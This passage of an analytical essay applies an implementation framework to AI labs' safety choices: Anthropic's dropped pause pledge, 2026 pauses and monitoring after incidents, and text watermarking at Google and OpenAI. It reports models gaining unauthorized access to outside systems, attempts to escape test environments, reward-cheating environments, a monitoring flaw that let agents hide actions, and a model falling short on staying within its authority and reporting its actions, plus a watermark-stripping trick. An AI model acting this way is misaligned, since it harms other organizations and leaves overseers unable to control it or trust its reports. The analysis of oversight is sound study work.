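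The employee replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. Some angry readers had that impression, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic because it dropped the rule before the rule was likely to become burdensome. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The employee argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal, and that the rule was distorting the company's work every day. Both points are reasonable, but they also support the critics' view that a pledge is a weak constraint if the company that made it can cancel it on its own.

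The two sides also disagree about what the pledge was. The employee calls it a "forcing function", a way to get safeguards into use. In CFIR's terms, that makes it an implementation strategy, which a lab can replace without giving up the innovation, in this case the safeguards. The critics see holding back a model that lacks safeguards as the safety method itself. On their reading, Anthropic adopted the method in 2023, apparently never used it, and abandoned it in 2026.

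### The response to the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Many responses were about reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The tasks and their scoring make up an RL environment.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Action |
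|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Freezes changes to its RL environments for about a month and starts moving engineers to security |
| July | OpenAI | Pauses research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| By August 18 | OpenAI | Pauses RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and holds back its largest planned RL run |
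| August | Anthropic | Pauses outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments for several weeks |
| August 28 | OpenAI | Starts the large run again |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Reports another incident, and pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | OpenAI | Resumes training |
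| November 30 | Anthropic | Announces a delay to its next model and a 14-day waiting period |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all RL training and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. The monitoring uses about one-fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

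An incident in September tested the new arrangements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitoring worked, but if the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin.

In October, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reported another flaw, which OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. Company documents can show that a lab adopted monitoring, but in this case outside investigators were needed to show how well it worked.

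None of OpenAI's pauses lasted very long. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a lab takes "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a sensible test, but outsiders can't apply it unless they can see the standard and the evidence. OpenAI restarted its large run after putting new requirements in place, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

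OpenAI was unusually frank about product pressure when it explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its actions to the user. The model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks. Customers want that persistence, but a model that has it is more likely to carry on without permission.

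#### Anthropic

Anthropic began its large shift to security before the July incidents. Its stated reason was that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, because its newest models had become attractive to thieves and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. Researchers also moved to security work, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

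During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its active RL environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It also admitted that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. After the July incidents, it built a real-time classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and a version for training.

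The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in the November delay, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that Amodei said no incident caused the delay. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These decisions are partial evidence against a prediction in the employee's February post that no frontier lab would slow development much on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI cited both its safety policy and the Hugging Face incident when it slowed down, but whether a few weeks counts as "much" is debatable.

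### Coding both episodes

The proposed coding below is based only on documents, without interviews or a second coder, so it gives the direction of each influence but no scores from -2 to +2. It treats the pledge to pause as an innovation, as the critics do. For the second episode, the innovation is wider monitoring combined with pauses until safeguards are ready.

| Construct | Pledge to pause | Monitoring and pauses |
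|---|---|---|
| Market Pressure | Hindered | Mixed |
| Critical Incidents | No evidence | Helped |
| Policies & Laws | Hindered | Little evidence |
| Societal Pressure | Little evidence | Probably helped |
| Tension for Change | Hindered | Helped |
| Relative Priority | Mixed | Helped |
| Incentive Systems | Hindered | Helped at Anthropic, no evidence at OpenAI |
| Available Resources | Hindered | Mixed |
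| Mission Alignment | Disputed | Helped, by the labs' own account |

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that revenue grew 1,300% in a year and that the company has $475 billion in commitments to pay for computing power over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. If a model is late, Anthropic therefore loses sales but still has to pay for computing power. According to thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

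Competition can also favor safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite such practices to fit in. But the mechanism is plausible, so a single rating for Market Pressure would hide two opposite effects on safety.

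The best documentary evidence of the harmful effect may be the difference between what a lab recommends for everyone and what it does alone. Amodei recommended that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The February policy likewise has one list for the company and a more demanding one for the industry. Competition is a natural explanation, although a lab also gives up nothing by recommending a rule that nobody has adopted.

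The July incidents fit CFIR's "Critical Incidents" construct badly. CFIR treats such events as disruptions from outside, but the labs' own models caused these incidents, and the disruption helped the safety methods. The construct fits Anthropic slightly better, because OpenAI's disclosure about its own models prompted the search in which Anthropic found its incidents.

**Policies & Laws.** In February, Anthropic complained that there was too little law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act all deal with published frameworks for managing severe risks, but the employee who led the rewrite thought no regulation had come close to requiring a pause.

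Such laws may even discourage ambitious promises. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, so a promise in that framework becomes a legal duty. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin calls weaker than its main policy. Legal exposure is only a possible reason for dropping the pledge, since neither the announcement nor the employee's post cites it as one.

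There is little to code for the summer response. OpenAI told the White House about its plans to delay the Astra model, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official who called this voluntary. The White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary, and it came in late September, after most of the pauses, so it can't explain them.

**Societal Pressure.** Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Neither lab's account of its pauses names bad press as a reason. Companies rarely admit to that in public, but the practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed anonymously described it readily. Low counts for this construct are therefore to be expected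 in company documents.

**Tension for Change.** Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The signatures are good evidence of dissatisfaction with the industry's pace, but signing doesn't commit anyone to slow down alone. In February the tension was in the opposite direction, since the person in charge of the policy wanted to escape the pledge. An analyst has to record what people find intolerable as well as how strongly they feel.

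The documents give their strongest evidence on **Relative Priority**, because Anthropic describes giving up other work for security. In April, security work took precedence over everything else where necessary, including research. The company also stopped building most new features, which is much harder than writing that security comes first. The exit criteria show that this priority was temporary. The pledge had raised the priority of safeguards that staff could realistically build, but not of those they thought impossible.

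**Incentive Systems.** Under the old policy, staff who reported that a model was too dangerous could have stopped the company's training. Under the new one, the employee expects that missing a public goal will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count in performance reviews. He concedes that this incentive is weaker than the threat of a pause. The exit criteria gave teams another reason to finish, though a team eager to return to its old work may do only the minimum. OpenAI's posts contain nothing about pay or performance reviews.

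**Available Resources.** Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's reading of its S-1, so Funding was hardly the problem. Computing power, which belongs under Materials & Equipment, was scarcer, as OpenAI's 20% overhead suggests. Engineers' time, which CFIR records mainly under Work Infrastructure, was also scarcer. RAND thinks that a company would need help from national security agencies, beyond its own resources, to meet the strictest security standard.

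Anthropic can cite its mission as a reason to slow down, because haste is dangerous, or to keep up, because a leading lab has more influence over the others. Calvin's list includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Because the Mission Alignment construct can support either decision, it can't explain why a lab made one of them.

### A simpler model

One could replace these constructs with a single rule that a lab uses a safety method when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure comes from people such as the lab's leaders and employees. Inconvenience is whatever makes a method annoying to adopt, even if it works as well as the alternative. The method might need unfamiliar software, add steps to a complicated process, or require skills the lab lacks. For instance, machine-learning researchers may neglect a method that involves managing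 human raters just because they dislike that work.

The model allows for three kinds of failure, and each suggests a different response. If the lab doesn't care, campaigners can add pressure. If it cares but finds the method too inconvenient, researchers can make the method easier to use. If the method would make the lab's AI systems uncompetitive, even a lot of pressure may fail, and researchers need a better method.

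This explains much of both episodes. The jailbreak classifiers were inconvenient, but the pledge created enough pressure to get them built. State-proof security was so inconvenient that no realistic pressure would have been enough. In July the pressure to monitor rose sharply, and OpenAI accepted overhead that it had previously avoided for many of its runs. The model also predicts that monitoring will last longer if somebody reduces the 20% overhead.

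But it misses at least three things that CFIR would record. A lab under pressure can adopt the method, but it can also weaken the rule or decide that the rule doesn't apply. Anthropic weakened its rule, and the employee felt pressure to find that the rule didn't apply. More pressure would not necessarily have produced more safety and might have produced less honest tests. An evaluator who asked about Incentive Systems would have a good chance of hearing about this.

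Some gaps involve neither weak pressure nor much inconvenience. Anthropic had monitoring tools and was eager to improve its security in April, but it gave too little attention to tests run by outside partners. That looks like a failure of Assessing Context or Planning, and the remedy is to list every place where the models run.

The simple model also covers nothing after adoption. OpenAI had adopted monitoring by September, but its staff took hours to stop a run. At Anthropic, automated checks flagged faulty environments, but people let some of them through. CFIR separates adoption from implementation and has constructs for the people who deliver a method, including their Capability and Opportunity.

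The nine CFIR constructs in the table fit both episodes partly because there are so many of them, and an analyst could have told a similar story if Anthropic had kept its pledge. The simple model has a related problem, because its explanation is circular if the only evidence that pressure exceeded inconvenience is that the lab adopted the method. Both models need measurements from before the decision. The simple model is probably enough for a first look at why a lab ignores a method, but CFIR is worth the extra work when somebody has to choose a remedy.

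### Why before and after are not enough

It is tempting to compare a lab in June with the same lab in September and credit the July incident with the difference. The lab's leaders, culture and products are mostly the same, so the comparison seems to hold a lot constant. But at OpenAI at least five things changed over the summer:

- The incident itself took place.
- Tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's policy.
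- Public attention to the lab's safety grew.
- Several senior people left, including the head of safety systems.
- The lab discussed its plans with the White House.

Suppose that each change has a fixed effect on how much the lab uses monitoring, and that the effects add up:

change in use = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅

A researcher who observes the lab once before and once after knows only the total change, which gives one equation with five unknowns and infinitely many solutions. The incident could account for all of the change or none of it. Even if each factor either mattered or didn't, 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations would include at least one cause. The effects probably don't simply add up, either. Evidence of Astra's hacking ability was surely more alarming after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

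OpenAI says that the incident and the evidence about Astra together added urgency, so its explanation doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic isn't much use as a comparison group either. It had its own incidents, and it started looking for them because of OpenAI's incident.

Monthly records of each lab's practices would help to date changes such as Anthropic's biggest reallocation of staff, which came before July. That timing rules out the July incidents as its cause and shows that a lab can make a large shift of staff to security without a public incident. The November delay may be another example, if Amodei's account of it is correct.

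Comparing two models inside the same lab would be better still. After the tests of August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but required it for Sol only in RL training and tests. The lab's leaders, competitors and earlier incident were the same for both models, so none of these can explain the difference on its own. The finding about Astra's abilities is the most likely reason, and the one OpenAI gave.

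## A worked comparison of text watermarking at Google and OpenAI

By 2024, Google and OpenAI each had a working **text watermark**, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize text from a company's own model. Google added its watermark to its chatbot, Gemini, that year. OpenAI waited until October 2026, and then turned its watermark on by default only in the European Union. The two companies are comparable because both had built the method and ran a chatbot with millions of users.

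### How a text watermark works

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A watermark changes the source of that randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate token, which looks random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. Google runs a knockout tournament of about 30 rounds, with new scores in each. The detector needs only the text and the key to recalculate the scores, and it then checks whether their average is unusually high.

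The arithmetic for a single round explains most of the method's weaknesses. Unmarked text has an average score of about 0.5. When the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is 3/4. When they are the same token, the chance stays at 1/2. If the candidates differ half the time, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. Over 200 tokens, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of about √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035, so 0.625 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5. Over 50 tokens, it is only about 1.8 standard deviations above. In a mathematical proof, where the next symbol is often forced, the candidates might differ a tenth of the time. The average over 200 tokens would then be 0.525, which could easily occur by chance.

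Editing also weakens the mark. Each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token affects its own score and the next four. Replacing a random tenth of the tokens leaves only about 59% (0.9⁵) with their original scores, and replacing a quarter leaves about 24%.

### Google puts it into Gemini

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the text watermark in May 2024 and conceded that it "isn't a silver bullet". Dathathri and colleagues report a live test in which Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and that of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

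This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make the text noticeably worse. But the test didn't measure whether people would leave a chatbot because they knew it marked their text, which turned out to be OpenAI's concern.

The watermark also added little delay, increasing the time per token on a small Google model by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. The team also adapted it to speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a large model by letting a smaller one propose the next few tokens. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if a company can't run it at scale.

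### OpenAI waits

OpenAI had started early. Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then a guest researcher at OpenAI. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI’s attempts to watermark AI text hit limits* recounts a lecture in which Aaronson said that an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents and unnamed insiders, that OpenAI had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. One insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". According to the passages in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), the documents rated the watermark 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created". The passages don't specify how much text is enough,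 so the figure may not apply to a short essay.

The blogger Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal on two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide favored the idea of a detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought one would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

The 30% figure is good evidence that OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, but it doesn't predict how much business a watermark would have lost. People often don't do what they tell a survey, and "less" could mean slightly less. The question also assumed a rival without a watermark. Google began watermarking Gemini's text about a year later, yet OpenAI waited two more years. Other competitors still had no watermark, so OpenAI's worry about losing users may have remained reasonable, or it may have had other reasons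 that mattered more.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI published its own reasons on the day of the Journal's article, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had prioritized marking images and audio, which it said people widely considered riskier than text. It also described three problems with a text watermark.

One was that the watermark is easy to remove. OpenAI's watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but not translation or rewording by another model. A user could also tell ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters from the output. In a scheme like Google's, the detector would then compute nearly every score from the wrong preceding tokens.

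OpenAI was right about this, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Google's watermark. How much it matters depends on what the watermark is for. A student who knows about the watermark can remove it in a minute, but a website could still use it to find thousands of fake reviews whose makers didn't remove it. Robust marks have the opposite problem, according to the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), because someone can edit a marked text to say something malicious and the mark will still attribute it to the company.

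OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Ordinary AI detectors pose a different problem, because they guess from style and may wrongly flag non-native writers who used no AI. A watermark detector looks for a secret pattern that an unaided writer has no special tendency to produce. But more accurate detection wouldn't remove the stigma OpenAI feared. If a researcher drafts a paper in Korean and has ChatGPT translate it, the detector would correctly flag the translation, and a journal editor might treat that as cheating.

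The last problem was false positives, since even a low rate produces many false accusations when people check a lot of text. OpenAI preferred signed metadata, a tamper-evident label attached to a file, because it has no false positives.

OpenAI's later figures support this concern. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain, the watermark it introduced. On 400-token passages, the detector identified about 92% of watermarked texts when they were unedited, 66% when a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms and 17% when a quarter were replaced. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives 62% rather than 66% for the second result and says OpenAI set the false-positive rate at 1% in such tests.

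Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of that length, of which ChatGPT wrote 100 and students wrote 900. The detector wrongly flags about 9 of the students' essays. If the cheats edited nothing, it also flags 92 of theirs, so 9% of the flags are false. If the cheats replaced a quarter of their words, it flags only 17 of theirs, and 35% of the flags are false. The 69% of users who expected false accusations therefore had reason to. A stricter threshold would protect more honest students but miss more cheats.

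OpenAI began adding signed metadata to its images in early 2024 while admitting that people could remove it, so ease of removal alone does not seem to have been enough for OpenAI to reject a mark. But missing metadata never leads to a false accusation of using AI, so OpenAI may have consistently applied a rule that a mark should above all not harm honest people. Under that rule, withholding the text watermark could have been a sound refusal rather than a failure of uptake. However, OpenAI published its reasons on the day of a critical article, so they may not be the reasons behind its decision a year earlier.

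### The matrix

In this comparison, the innovation is watermarking a chatbot's text by default, each company is an inner setting, and the outcome is whether ordinary users got watermarked text in 2024. The ratings use CFIR's scale from -2 to +2, with X for mixed evidence. They are illustrative, because they come from documents and press reports rather than interviews, and no second analyst checked them.

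| Construct | Google | Evidence | OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Evidence Base | +2 | Live test on about 20 million responses | +1 | Reportedly 99.9% effective, given enough text |
| Innovation Design | -1 | Rewording weakens the mark | -2 | "Trivial" for bad actors to get around |
| Innovation Cost | +2 | 0.57% slower on a small model | No evidence | |
| Compatibility | +2 | Works with speculative sampling | +1 | Ready at the press of a button, according to one insider |
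| Market Pressure | No evidence | | -2 | Nearly 30% of users would use ChatGPT less |
| Local Attitudes | No evidence | | X | Public in favor; users feared false accusations |
| Policies & Laws | No evidence | | No evidence | |
| Human Equality-Centeredness | No evidence | | -1 | Concern about stigma for non-native English writers |
| Relative Priority | +2 | Live test and custom engineering | -1 | Images and audio came first |
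| Motivation of High-level Leaders | +1 | Google DeepMind's chief executive co-wrote the paper | No evidence | The Journal describes wavering employees |

Some of these labels fit poorly. Market Pressure here discouraged adoption, much as launch dates did in the invented lab. OpenAI scores -1 for Human Equality-Centeredness because its concern for equality made it hesitate, not because it cared too little. Nobody should try to remove that barrier by making the company care less.

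#### Which constructs differ

Only four constructs have a rating for both labs. Evidence Base and Compatibility were positive at both, so they probably don't explain much of the difference. Innovation Design was negative at both, with -1 for Google and -2 for OpenAI. That gap reflects OpenAI's stronger language more than any known difference between the watermarks, and an analyst who didn't know which company had launched might well have rated both the same.

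Relative Priority is the only construct with opposite signs at the two companies, so it is the obvious candidate for a difference-maker. But Google's +2 is based on work the company did to launch the watermark, so the rating partly describes the outcome it is meant to explain. An analyst would need to know how Google ranked the project before the live test.

The table has gaps because Google's evidence comes mostly from a scientific paper, which covers speed and text quality, while OpenAI's comes mostly from leaked documents and a public defense of its decision, which cover users and risks. Google may have had a survey as discouraging as OpenAI's that nobody leaked. If so, Market Pressure was the same at both companies and can't explain why only one of them launched a watermark.

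#### What two cases can't exclude

With one success and one failure, a construct that has nothing to do with the result will still favor the success half the time, unless the ratings tie. Several explanations outside the table also fit:

- OpenAI may have had more to lose, since ChatGPT was the leading chatbot and Gemini was trying to catch up.
- Google runs a search engine, which gets worse if the web fills with machine-written text that nobody can identify.
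- Google already had a SynthID watermark for images, so the text version could join an existing program.
- The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Google may have prepared early.

More documents from 2024 could make some of these explanations less likely, but Google and OpenAI differ in too many ways for a comparison to single out one cause.

### The law arrives

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to make its output, including text, detectable by machines. Adobe notes that companies must do this only as far as is technically feasible, and that the Act doesn't prescribe a technique. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is greater.

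The duty to *tell readers* about AI text is much narrower. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that it generally applies only to text published to inform the public on certain matters of public interest, and that it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. Californian transparency rules took effect the same week. As originally enacted, California's AI Transparency Act requires marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. The policy institute CEPA reports that the US has no federal requirement.

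On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. Developers elsewhere who use its API can turn on the watermark, which is off by default. Only approved organizations can use the detector. A month later, TIMEWELL (2026), an online explainer, still described the rollout as "EU-first, rolling out". Google continues to use SynthID in Gemini, according to CEPA.

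OpenAI said it acted "in response to EU regulatory requirements", and there is good reason to believe it. Its main technical objection still applied, as the 17% detection rate after editing shows. TextGrain differs from older designs, but a better watermark would be as useful in Canada as in France, so the new design can't explain why OpenAI limited it to the EU. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a combination of two earlier watermarks that keeps the model's word probabilities intact and reduces repetition, at some cost to detection. OpenAI says that TextGrain performed at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including Google's.

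This comparison within OpenAI is more informative than the one between the companies, for the same reason as the comparison of Astra with Sol. The most obvious difference between the EU and other regions is the law, so Policies & Laws deserves a +2 at OpenAI inside the EU for October 2026. But OpenAI also wants to learn from the rollout, and it may be using Europe as a trial. That explanation will be more plausible if OpenAI extends the watermark to other regions without a legal duty to do so.

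The legal explanation only partly fits Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic introduced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August, also to comply with the EU rules, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that it marks text from new models worldwide. The reason may be a technical limitation rather than a stronger commitment to transparency. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* mentions a leading provider, probably Anthropic, that marks text everywhere because it can't yet limit the feature by region. The same law can therefore have different effects depending on a company's software.

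The law may also have worked partly by reducing Market Pressure. A company that marks its text loses less business if its competitors have to do the same. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* (2026) reports that xAI was the only major developer that didn't sign the EU's voluntary code on marking, although the Act still applies to xAI. Outside the EU, OpenAI has left the watermark off by default even though Google and Anthropic mark their text, so fear of losing business to those two can't be its whole reason for doing so.

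### Records that would change the ratings

| Interview or record | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Google's surveys of Gemini users before the launch | Market Pressure at Google would fall to -2 if many said they would leave |
| Messages between Google's lawyers and the Gemini team in 2023 and 2024 | Policies & Laws at Google would rise to +1 or +2 if the coming EU law influenced the launch |
| Google's project rankings from before the live test | Relative Priority at Google would fall if the watermark ranked low |
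| Dated OpenAI memos about non-native English writers | Human Equality-Centeredness would move toward 0 if the concern first appeared in August 2024 |
| An interview with whoever could have approved the launch at OpenAI | Motivation of High-level Leaders would get a rating |
| Speed tests of the 2023 watermark on ChatGPT | Innovation Cost at OpenAI would get a rating |

OpenAI can now also check its survey against behavior by comparing changes in ChatGPT use inside and outside the EU after the rollout. A clear drop only in the EU would support the -2 for Market Pressure. Steady use would suggest that the survey was too pessimistic but wouldn't prove it, because the users in the survey imagined a rival without a watermark, and EU law now requires ChatGPT's rivals to mark their text too.
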